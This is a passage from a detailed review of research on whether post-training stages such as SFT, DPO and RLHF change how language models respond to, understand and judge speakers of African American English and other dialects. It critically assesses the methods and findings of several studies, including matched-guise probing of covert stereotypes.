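Here $a(x)$ is how much the stage favoured the dialect reply after request $x$. The matching bonus is $a(x)$ for a dialect user minus $a(x)$ for an SAE user. The invented numbers below are average log-probabilities per token for one pair of replies about the sister and the theatre tickets.

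| Request | Reply | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | AAE ("who keep dragging you") | −2.40 | −2.46 | −0.06 |
| AAE | Standard ("who keeps dragging you") | −0.90 | −0.86 | +0.04 |
| SAE | AAE | −2.60 | −2.65 | −0.05 |
| SAE | Standard | −0.85 | −0.82 | +0.03 |

After the AAE request, DPO lowered the AAE reply's log-probability by 0.06 nats (natural-log units) per token and raised the SAE reply's by 0.04, a difference of −0.10. After the SAE request, it lowered the AAE reply's by 0.05 and raised the SAE reply's by 0.03, a difference of −0.08. The matching bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.02 nats per token.

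The double subtraction solves two problems with the reward-model tests. Each value of $a$ compares replies to the same request, so any constant that depends on the request cancels. Any penalty for awkward wording in the AAE reply also cancels if it is equal after both requests. But the subtraction also removes any general penalty for AAE. In the example, DPO moved against AAE by 0.08 even for the SAE user, and the bonus does not reflect this.

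The matching bonus is also the change in how much the model adapts to the AAE user. Before DPO, the AAE reply trailed the standard one by 1.50 after the AAE request and by 1.75 after the SAE request, so the model was already adapting by 0.25. After DPO, the gaps were 1.60 and 1.83, so it was adapting by 0.23. A negative bonus means that the model adapts less than before, though it may still adapt considerably.

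### Matching bonuses in ten model families

The table gives the results for DPO. Kou and colleagues define the prestige-minus-stigmatised contrast as the average bonus for British and Australian spelling minus the average bonus for AAE and Singlish. They published separate figures for casual SAE for only six of the ten lineages.

| DPO update | AAE | Singlish | Casual SAE | British spelling | Raw contrast | Adjusted contrast |
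|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.009 | 0.005 | −0.007 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.018 | −0.007 | −0.004 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.021 | −0.015 | −0.013 | −0.002 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.017 | −0.031 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.026 | −0.025 | −0.028 | −0.014 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.013 | −0.004 | – | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
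| Tülu-2-7B | −0.011 | −0.012 | – | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Tülu-2-13B | −0.010 | −0.008 | – | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Tülu-3-8B | −0.018 | −0.023 | −0.007 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.014 | −0.009 | – | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The bonus for AAE was negative in nine lineages. It applies to every token, so a value of −0.018 adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply. DPO then multiplies the odds of the AAE reply against the standard one by a factor about one-sixth as large for the AAE user as for the SAE user. The AAE reply was already very unlikely, so a change of this size may not show in a chatbot's actual replies.

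The exception is OLMo-2-32B, whose DPO stage increased matching for every variety, and most for Singlish, so its raw contrast is negative. Kou and colleagues trace this to the stage's tendency to raise the probability of replies that were unlikely under the SFT model. This tendency was more than twice as strong as in any other lineage. Dialect replies are less likely than replies with British spelling, so they gained more. Size alone cannot explain the reversal, because the other 32-billion-parameter lineage did not show it.

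To separate the effect of the variety from that of improbability, the researchers fitted a regression:

$$\text{MB} = b_0 + b_1 P + b_2 L + b_3 N + e$$

Here $P$ is 1 for British and Australian spelling and 0 for AAE and Singlish. $L$ is the average log-probability of the dialect or British-style reply under the SFT model, and $N$ is the logarithm of its length in tokens, both put on a common scale. The residual is $e$. The adjusted contrast, $b_1$, is the gap that would remain between equally likely replies of the same length. It was positive in all ten lineages and averaged 0.020 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.027). Without the adjustment, the average was 0.011 (0.000 to 0.020).

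Kou and colleagues recommend reporting both contrasts. The raw contrast measures what DPO did to the actual pairs of replies, while the adjusted one estimates what it would have done if AAE replies were as likely as British ones. In practice they seldom would be, since British spelling changes a few letters and AAE changes grammar and words. If the two groups overlap little in probability, the regression has to extrapolate, and its result depends on the relationship being linear. This hardly matters for nine lineages, because both contrasts are positive. For OLMo-2-32B, only the adjusted contrast supports the claim that DPO favoured prestigious spelling.

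### Is the contrast about prestige?

Kou and colleagues had not preregistered the regression. They added the comparison within requests later, and fitted it to each lineage after seeing the results for OLMo-2-32B. The preregistered model gave a positive effect of prestige in nine lineages, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The average effect across lineages was 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041.

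The two analyses differ so much in precision because they generalise to different things. The registered model treats the four varieties as a sample from all varieties, and four are too few to tell whether prestige matters or whether British, Australian, AAE and Singlish happen to differ for other reasons. The later test treats these four as the only ones of interest and generalises only to other requests. It is therefore good evidence that DPO affected the spelling varieties and the two dialects differently, but it is hardly better than the registered model as evidence about prestige.

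Like the convergence ranking, the contrast has the weakness of comparing spelling with grammar and vocabulary. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this and partly answer it with Singlish particles (short words such as "lah"), which are vocabulary rather than grammar. The particles' bonus had the opposite sign from that of British spelling in seven of the ten lineages. But the comparison is still uneven, because a particle adds a word to the sentence, while writing "colour" for "color" only changes how a word is spelled.

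The matching bonus is also hard to compare across varieties because it is an average over all tokens in the reply, with no adjustment for how many differ between the two versions. Suppose that DPO reduces matching by 0.1 nats for each changed word, whatever the variety. A 100-token reply with two British spellings would get a bonus of −0.002, and one with 18 AAE features would get −0.018. Those are about the values in several lineages, so the gap between British spelling and AAE there could arise even if DPO treated every variety alike. A uniform penalty could not produce opposite signs, though. In OLMo-2-1B and Tülu-3-8B, the bonus was clearly above zero for British spelling and clearly below zero for AAE, so the two varieties did fare differently in at least those models. Dividing each bonus by the number of changed words would be an easy way to check the other lineages.

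The contrast leaves out casual SAE, the most useful control. In OLMo-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, DPO reduced matching much more for AAE than for casual SAE. The difference was smaller in OLMo-2-13B and negligible in OLMo-2-1B. In OLMo-3-7B, DPO reduced matching slightly more for casual SAE. A general loss of responsiveness to informal writing can therefore explain some of the negative AAE bonuses, but probably not all of them.

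The order was reversed during SFT, when matching fell more for casual SAE than for AAE, by 0.032 compared with 0.017 in OLMo-2-1B and by 0.037 compared with 0.015 in OLMo-2-7B. Matching for British spelling rose in both models. SFT involves no comparisons between answers, so a negative AAE bonus can arise without annotators or a reward model that prefer SAE. The raw contrast between the prestigious and stigmatised varieties was larger for SFT than for DPO in both lineages. RLVR changed almost nothing, with an AAE bonus of −0.002 in OLMo-2-7B.

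The pattern for AAE is also less uniform outside the ten lineages. For 13 other models, the researchers compared the base version directly with the final release. The AAE bonus was negative in seven and positive in six, including three of the four Qwen models. After adjustment, matching for British and Australian spelling still did better than matching for AAE in 12 of the 13. So post-training as a whole often leaves models more responsive to AAE by this measure, though usually less so than to British spelling.

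### From these tests to a live training run

Reinforcement learning with a reward model scores only answers the chatbot itself produces. After SFT, most models already answer AAE prompts almost entirely in SAE, so a reward model would rarely have an AAE answer to penalise. The penalty Mire and colleagues found is therefore unlikely to explain why AAE disappeared from replies. It would matter more if developers wanted to bring AAE back, because a reward model of this kind would penalise the chatbot each time it used AAE.

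Even then, the results do not show how strong that pressure is. Mire and colleagues compared two versions of the same answer, whereas in training an AAE answer would compete with answers that differ in content, and a helpful AAE answer might still score higher than a vague SAE one. A direct test would vary dialect and quality independently, including comparisons of good AAE answers with poor SAE ones. Mire and colleagues also chose their 17 reward models for benchmark results and variety, so these are not a sample of the models that developers used to train popular chatbots.

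For most AAE speakers, the more relevant case is an AAE request followed by two answers in SAE, one better than the other. If the reward model picks the worse answer more often than it would after an SAE request, training on such requests would teach the chatbot to give AAE speakers worse advice. Neither reward-model study covers this case, since Mire and colleagues measured accuracy with the request and both answers in AAE, and Yang used only one answer per question. The four-point drop therefore may not predict how well these models would judge SAE answers to AAE requests.

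The matching bonus measures how direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the probabilities of prepared replies in completed training runs, so it does not depend on guesses about which answers a chatbot would have produced. It cannot show that anyone's preference for Standard American English caused the change, because DPO trains one set of parameters on all its data. Learning from pairs of standard answers can shift the probability of African American English replies as a side effect.

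The AAE bonus is also a poor guide to visible behaviour. IBM's Granite 3.3 had a bonus of 0.021 from base model to final release, one of the highest in the study. Yet its convergence ratio for AAE fell from 0.092 in the base model to 0.001 in the release. Post-training likely made AAE much less probable for all users, a change the bonus excludes by design, while making the small remaining probability depend more on how the user writes.

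The two studies have one DPO stage in common, that of Tülu-2-7B. Mire and colleagues used its implicit reward as one of their 17 reward models. It penalised rule-based AAE answers with a *d* of 0.45 after AAE requests and 0.40 after SAE requests, and was one of only two models with a larger penalty for the AAE user. This agrees only loosely with the negative bonus of −0.011 that Kou and colleagues found using different requests and translation rules, because Mire and colleagues' two *d* values may be based on different spreads and nobody has tested whether they differ significantly. On the human-written texts, the same DPO stage favoured AAE, with a *d* of −0.49.

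Kou and colleagues planned to calculate the matching bonus for released reward models too, but did not. That test would show whether separate reward models also treat a dialect reply less favourably when the user writes in the dialect. Most might not, since Mire and colleagues found that the penalty for AAE answers was slightly smaller after an AAE request in 13 of their 17 models.

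## Whether models understand dialect worse after post-training

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a question that someone had typed into Google: "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid". The model correctly answered no. When they changed "is there" to "is it", as speakers of AAE and Appalachian English can do without changing the meaning, the model answered yes.

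The base model may already have had this gap, or post-training may have caused it. If the base model got both versions right, post-training made it worse at AAE. If the base model got both wrong, post-training improved it only on the SAE version, and AAE speakers are no worse off than before.

### A word-guessing game in three national varieties

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was the first study to compare models' accuracy on dialects before and after post-training. It used dialogues from *MD3* (2023), in which English speakers in the United States, India and Nigeria play a word-guessing game. One player gives hints about a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The researchers kept only the successful games and cut each transcript just before the right guess. They then gave a language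 model a short description of the game and the transcript, and it had to supply the secret word without producing any forbidden ones.

The nine models tested came from the Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B families. The Llama base model correctly guessed about 5% of the words and the Mistral base model about 8%, with almost no difference between the varieties. A gap between the varieties appeared during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table gives the gains, in percentage points, for two models fine-tuned from Mistral.

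| Model after SFT | US English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Scores rose in all three varieties, but almost twice as much in US English as in Indian English. The largest disparity in the study was 17.1 points, compared with about one point before post-training. The gap also widened in relative terms. Starting from about 8%, OpenChat would have reached roughly 44% in US English and 28% in Indian English, so the ratio of Indian to US English scores fell from near parity to under two thirds.

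Preference training had much less effect. DPO, which turned Mistral SFT into the chat model Zephyr, significantly raised accuracy in US English. Reinforcement learning, which turned OpenChat into Starling, caused no significant changes, though accuracy fell most in Nigerian English. That possible drop is the study's strongest evidence that post-training made a model worse at a dialect.

It is less clear that SFT created a difference in understanding. The base model fails more than 90% of the games in every variety, probably because it doesn't follow the format and, for instance, continues the dialogue with another hint. It could already have understood American hints better, with its low scores hiding the difference until SFT taught it to answer. Showing the base model a few solved games first might have raised its scores enough to check this.

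Different people also played the games, so the dialogues are not paired texts, and the Indian hints may have been harder to follow for reasons other than dialect. Any improvement in a model can help less on harder games. The results may not carry over to AAE, because *MD3* deliberately covers national varieties instead of dialects associated with an ethnic group.

The same study's results for other languages suggest that the content of the SFT data matters. About 13% of Tülu 2's SFT data was non-English, and its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English, and its accuracy on a question-answering test fell significantly in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues worked with released checkpoints, so they could not test whether adding dialect to the SFT data would have a similar effect.

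### An experiment in which the gap narrowed

Scores in *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) point the other way. The paper aimed to make models write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, but it also tested their understanding of AAE after each stage. It used GLUE, a set of tests such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and a version of GLUE converted into AAE with VALUE's rules.

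Before SFT, each model was pretrained further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. SFT then used ordinary answers in standard English. Each cell in the table gives the SAE score, the AAE score and, in brackets, the gap.

| Model | Start | After extra pretraining | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 / 56.1 (12.3) | 59.1 / 50.3 (8.8) | 64.0 / 65.6 (−1.6) | 63.6 / 64.8 (−1.2) |
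| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 / 43.2 (9.7) | 46.6 / 38.8 (7.8) | 49.3 / 43.8 (5.5) | 49.5 / 44.1 (5.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 / 52.8 (10.0) | 50.6 / 42.3 (8.3) | 50.8 / 43.7 (7.1) | 51.0 / 45.1 (5.9) |

The gap between SAE and AAE scores narrowed during SFT in all three models, even though the example answers were in standard English. But a narrower gap did not always mean better scores on AAE. The extra pretraining lowered every score and narrowed the gaps only because SAE scores fell more. By the end of SFT, Qwen scored over nine points higher on AAE than at the start, Llama scored about the same and Gemma scored nine points lower.

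The experiment does not cleanly test ordinary SFT, because the models had just been trained on millions of words in other varieties of English, which may have helped them benefit from SFT on AAE. Gemma had also already been tuned before the experiment. Llama's scores are low for a benchmark in which most tests offer only two or three answers, so the model may often have been guessing. Oddly, Qwen did better in AAE than in SAE after SFT, which suggests that the two averages may not be fully comparable.

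DPO changed the gap by at most 1.2 points. This is weak evidence about normal preference training, because Painter and colleagues trained the models to prefer answers in the three target dialects over standard ones. Training Qwen to write in one dialect did not help it understand another. After SFT on answers in a single target dialect, Qwen scored between 53% and 58% on the AAE tests, compared with 65.6% after SFT on standard answers.

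### Differences that exist before post-training

To test models before post-training, Yang measured how well nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families predict AAE. The AAE texts come from ReDial, a benchmark introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024). Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who do not speak AAE checked that they kept the essential information.

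The AAE versions were harder for all nine base models to predict. Loss was higher by 0.56 nats per token on average, or about 75% higher perplexity, and the difference ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats across models. Post-training cannot have created this difference. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, described a similar gap between tweets statistically associated with African American and white users. Perplexity was higher for the tweets associated with African American users at every model size, and the gap did not close as the models grew.

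Text that is hard to predict may still be easy to understand. Someone who would never guess that the next word is "finna" can know what it means. The loss gap shows that base models have learned the forms of AAE less well, but it doesn't measure how often this leads to a wrong answer.

Yang also compared what the models would learn from each version of a problem. A gradient is the list of changes to a model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its loss on a text. For each problem $i$, Yang calculated

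$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x;\theta), \qquad s_i = \cos\big(g(x_i^{\text{SAE}}),\, g(x_i^{\text{AAE}})\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token and $\theta$ is the parameters. A full gradient has billions of entries, so Yang compressed each one to 8,192 numbers, which approximately preserves these similarities. The average similarity was 0.35 between the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem and 0.57 between two unrelated problems in SAE. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE text gave a similarity of 0.36, about the same as rewriting it in AAE.

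This result is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it seems. Predicting the next token depends heavily on spelling and grammar, so a model can learn similar things about form from two SAE texts even if their topics differ. The comparison leaves out unrelated pairs with one text in each dialect. If such pairs scored only 0.2, the score of 0.35 would mean the models do pick up the shared content. The similarity was also almost unrelated to whether a model answered both versions correctly (correlation of −0.013), so it is a poor guide to understanding.

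Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Across the tokenizers Yang tested, AAE tweets needed on average 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE translations. To see whether this explains the errors, Yang made nine tuned models read every problem one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. How the tokenizer splits AAE during use is therefore probably not the main cause, although it could still have affected what the model learned in training. Evidence from rule-generated Singaporean English also suggests that token count is not the main cause. It needs fewer tokens than SAE, yet Pan and colleagues found larger accuracy losses for it than for AAE.

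The models also represent the two dialects differently. A simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect from a model's activations at the point where it gives its answer. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time, and at least 86% when the model read single characters. This difference need not be harmful, because a model has to recognize AAE to interpret "is it a difference" correctly.

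Yang concludes that every stage of development adds to the disadvantage. There is good evidence that pretraining does so for prediction. But Yang trained no models and measured the accuracy gap only in tuned ones, so the study cannot show whether post-training widened or narrowed that gap.

### How large the gap is in finished models

The size of the gap depends on how researchers make the dialect text and which questions they count. Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE's rules to rewrite three sets of multiple-choice questions in six dialects. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, and report losses of up to 20%. That figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in SAE, so rewording could only lower the score. On MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, Gemma lost 15.6% of its correct answers when the questions were in AAE. But about as many of its wrong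 answers became right, so its overall accuracy was 34.2% in AAE and 34.1% in SAE.

When the researchers counted all rewritten questions, scores were 0.5 to 3.6 points lower on the AAE versions in the other eight combinations of model and test. The largest drops were for Singaporean English, at up to 5.6 points.

They traced much of the loss to three rules: "it" for "there", "y'all" for "you", and a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, as in "Alpha emission a type of what?" On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss in the American dialects tested. But the "it" rule applied to only about 1,600 of nearly 33,000 questions, and the "y'all" rule to even fewer, so the three rules do not explain most of the loss on the whole test. The analysis also counted only questions that the models had answered correctly in SAE. Any rewording might make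 some of those answers wrong, and there was no control with reworded SAE questions to show how many.

*EnDive*, which used GPT-4o to write its dialect text, reports much larger losses on some tasks. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 73.6% in SAE to 62.3% in AAE on a logic test, and from 81.7% to 54.8% on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. But it lost only about one point on yes-or-no questions about a passage. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored higher in AAE than in SAE on a programming test (86.5% versus 74.3%).

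The pronoun result probably reflects the translations more than the model's understanding of AAE. The model's accuracy was almost the same in Chicano, Jamaican and Singaporean English (54% to 55%), although Chicano English differs far less from SAE than the other two. Scores this close to the 50% expected from guessing suggest that translation often removed the clue needed to answer the question. Native speakers rated a sample of 120 translations highly for keeping the meaning, but a translation can keep the general meaning and still lose one crucial word. The benchmark also excludes translations that stayed close to the original, which makes the average loss larger than it would be for lighter dialect.

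ReDial's human-written problems provide better evidence. The table gives the newest results, which Yang obtained with a corrected version of the benchmark. All eight models are tuned, and all reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | SAE | AAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | −3.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | −4.4 |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | −1.5 |
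| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | −1.6 |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | −4.2 |

An accuracy gap of a few percentage points matters more when a model is nearly always right, because it means a larger relative increase in errors. GPT-5.5 made about a third more errors in AAE than in SAE, and Qwen 27B made over 50% more.

Unfamiliar wording does not fully explain these losses. In a separate test of nine smaller tuned models, Yang found that AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23. Deleting 15% of the characters made the problems harder to predict than AAE did, but lowered accuracy less. Lin and colleagues had already found that their larger models did worse on AAE than on misspelled SAE that was equally hard to predict. Rule-generated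 AAE also hurt performance less than the versions that speakers had written.

Some of that extra damage may come from lost information. GPT-4o failed one programming task because it did not take "you gon' write a python function" as an instruction to name the function "python_function". A human programmer could easily make the same mistake. Other errors look more like failures to understand AAE, such as misreading a double negative. Asking the models to restate each problem in standard English before solving it generally raised their scores, but their accuracy on AAE still did not reach their ordinary accuracy on SAE. It also made the replies longer, so AAE speakers would have to pay more.

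*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) separately compared AAE and SAE prompts and found that the models' explanations also differed in readability and complexity.

### Whether training on reasoning helps

The early ReDial results suggest that reinforcement learning may narrow the gap, though much of o1's advantage over GPT-4o may come from writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% in SAE to 71.6% in AAE, while o1, which OpenAI trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. About 80% of GPT-4o's loss came from the planning problems, where its accuracy dropped from 78% to 31%. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its overall loss shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3 without further training.

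In Yang's newer results, however, step-by-step reasoning was associated with a smaller gap in four of the eight models and a larger one in the other four. o1 and GPT-4o may also differ from each other in more than their post-training, as may GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Researchers could test this directly with the open OLMo checkpoints. Yang has already converted ReDial to multiple choice, so researchers could read the probability of each answer letter, as the sycophancy study did, without requiring the base model to follow instructions. If the base models already lost three or four points on AAE, most of the gap seen in finished models would predate post-training.

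## Whether post-training changes how models judge dialect speakers

A model can answer an AAE speaker's question correctly and still make unflattering guesses about the speaker. Those guesses could harm applicants if an employer or landlord used the model to screen them. The guesses are also easier to track across training stages than accuracy, because the usual test only requires the model to predict the next word, which a base model can do as easily as a chatbot.

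### Matched-guise probing

The test comes from social psychology. In 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues published experiments in which people heard the same passage in two languages or accents, called guises, and rated each speaker's character. Because the content stayed the same, the researchers attributed any difference in the ratings to attitudes toward people who speak each language or accent.

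Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this technique to language models. They put a text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to an adjective as the next word. For paired texts, the association score of adjective $x$ is

$$q(x; v, \theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid v(t_a^i); \theta)}{P(x \mid v(t_s^i); \theta)}$$

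Here $t_a^i$ and $t_s^i$ are the AAE and SAE versions of text $i$, $n$ is the number of pairs, $v$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the model. A positive score means the adjective is more likely after AAE.

Suppose there are only two pairs and the adjective is "lazy". The model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.12% after "my sister keep dragging me to the movies" and 0.10% after the SAE version. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.18. For the second pair, the probabilities are 0.09% and 0.10%, which gives −0.11. The average is about 0.04, so "lazy" is roughly 4% more likely after AAE. A score this small from two pairs isn't meaningful, since almost any change of wording shifts the probabilities a little. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets and several prompts.

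They also compared 2,000 AAE tweets with 2,000 unrelated SAE tweets. This is more realistic, because two job applicants are unlikely to post the same thing in different dialects, but the scores then reflect differences in topic as well as dialect.

### Traits, jobs and court decisions

The study covered 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes each of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. A 2012 replication added ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2.

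The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The human lists included some positive words, such as "musical" and "loyal", where the models' lists had "dirty", "rude" and "aggressive". On average, the models' lists were less favourable than any of the human ones. Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test with Appalachian English and with noisy text, and concluded that the stereotypes were not just a reaction to dialect or unusual spelling in general.

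When the prompt asked for an occupation, the models most associated AAE with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least associated it with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In a mock trial, the models had to choose between "convicted" and "acquitted" for a person accused of an unspecified crime, whose only statement was one tweet. They chose conviction for 68.7% of the AAE texts and 62.1% of the SAE texts. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the AAE texts and 22.8% of the SAE texts. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so these figures isolate the influence of dialect, but they don't show how a model would weigh it against real evidence.

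Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback. The other ten models also showed the prejudice, which is strong evidence that pretraining alone can produce it. Larger models predicted AAE text more accurately but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers, so better knowledge of AAE did not reduce the prejudice.

### What human feedback changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues call these stereotypes covert because the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt stereotypes, they replaced the tweets with words such as "Black" and "White". They then compared GPT-3 (davinci) with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). Of the two, OpenAI had trained only GPT-3.5 on human feedback.

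| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: favourability of the top five adjectives | 0.22 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Overt: strength of the 1933 stereotype | 0.14 | −0.12 | Yes |
| Covert: favourability of the top five adjectives | −1.15 | −1.03 | No |
| Covert: strength of the 1933 stereotype | 0.15 | 0.19 | No |

Stereotype strength is the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of all other adjectives, so an increase that affects every adjective equally cancels out.

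GPT-3.5 described Black people much more favourably than GPT-3 did when the prompt named their race, but its associations with African American English hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers know about overt racism and train against it, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standardized American English equally.

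This influential result comes from comparing one pair of models. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so pretraining may explain some of the difference. With only nine prompts per model, the test could also easily have missed a moderate change. The covert scores are compatible with a small drop in stereotype strength or a rise of about 50%. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the increase from 0.15 to 0.19 is too uncertain to support that claim.

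### An experiment that ran the training itself

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained their own models instead of comparing released ones. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data on helpful and harmless answers, using three methods: DPO; ORPO, which also learns from pairs of answers but needs no reference model; and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against others to the same request. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

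They then repeated the matched-guise test with plain sentences as prompts. The table gives average covert association scores, combining paired and unpaired tweets. Positive scores mean a stronger association with AAE.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Neutral traits | Favourable traits | Low-prestige jobs | High-prestige jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
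| After DPO | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.34 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Meta's Llama 3 Instruct | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.15 |

Barnhart and colleagues conclude that training changed the covert associations only marginally. That fits the overall pattern of scores but understates the effect of DPO, which widened the gap between unfavourable and favourable traits from 0.12 to 0.31, and the gap between low-prestige and high-prestige jobs from 0.10 to 0.43. High-prestige jobs went from being about 5% less likely after AAE than after SAE to 29% less likely.

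DPO may have changed how the model responds to what people tweet about more than how it responds to their dialect. It lowered the average job score by 0.24 on unpaired tweets, but by only 0.02 on paired tweets.

The gaps changed less under ORPO and RLOO, but these runs also barely changed the model in other ways. When the researchers scored 1,000 of each model's answers with two reward models, only DPO clearly improved on the base model, and its gain was about a quarter of that of Meta's own Instruct version. The associations' stability after such weak training is poor evidence that they would resist stronger training.

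Changing the preference data made little difference to the overall pattern. The team tried longer training, a safety dataset from Peking University and 200,000 examples from OLMo's preference data. They also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of Anthropic's examples into AAE, hoping that more exposure to the dialect would reduce the bias. On paired tweets, training on the translations raised the average trait score by 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the originals. This is unsurprising because the translated pairs had AAE on both sides, so they exposed the model to AAE without training it to judge AAE and SAE speakers alike.

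### Whether SFT makes the associations harder to change

In another run, Barnhart and colleagues put Llama 3 through SFT on 100,000 examples before DPO. The average trait score on paired tweets moved by only 0.05, compared with 0.18 without SFT. They conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. If so, the usual order of post-training, with SFT first, would make those biases harder to correct later.

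However, the two runs differed in more than SFT. In the run with SFT, DPO used batches twice as large, so it made half as many updates per pass through the data. The learning rate was the same, but the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes) was different. Fewer updates could produce smaller changes even without calcification.

The same problem affects a comparison with Mistral 7B, whose average trait score moved by 0.04. That run also used the larger batches and the other optimiser, and neither reward model scored Mistral's answers higher after DPO. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that training settings might explain the difference between Llama and Mistral, but those settings might also explain their SFT result.

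### A U-shaped pattern

In Llama 3, both unfavourable adjectives such as "cruel" and favourable ones such as "brilliant" became more likely after AAE, while neutral adjectives barely changed. Prejudice against AAE speakers should make unfavourable adjectives more likely but favourable ones less likely. Barnhart and colleagues concede that the pattern in Llama 3 "may not be what one would consider biased".

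One possible explanation is that AAE tweets make the model more likely to produce a strong opinion of some kind. After an SAE sentence, "the person is" might more often continue with something that isn't on the list of traits, such as "right" or "at home". This difference would raise the scores of "cruel" and "brilliant" together, and would be only weak evidence of how the model judges AAE speakers.

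Abdullah and Orji (2026) report a similar pattern in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. When they asked ten models to describe a possible roommate, both "dirty" and "clean" became more likely after text in AAE, and both "loud" and "quiet" after text in Nigerian Pidgin. In such pairs, the probability of the negative word rose more than that of the positive word after AAE, so some prejudice remained, but the two rose almost equally after Pidgin.

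The U shape also weakens measures based on the top five adjectives, like the favourability scores of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. All five could be unfavourable even if a dozen favourable adjectives ranked just below them. The difference between unfavourable and favourable traits is more informative, and in the base version of Llama 3 it was a modest 0.12.

By that measure, Meta's full post-training did not remove the prejudice. The gap between good and bad traits was 0.18 in Llama 3 Instruct, slightly larger than in the base model. Scores for every kind of trait are lower in Llama 3 Instruct, and Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias, because most traits are now more associated with SAE. But since the scores fell for both good and bad traits, the drop does not clearly show a judgement about speakers.

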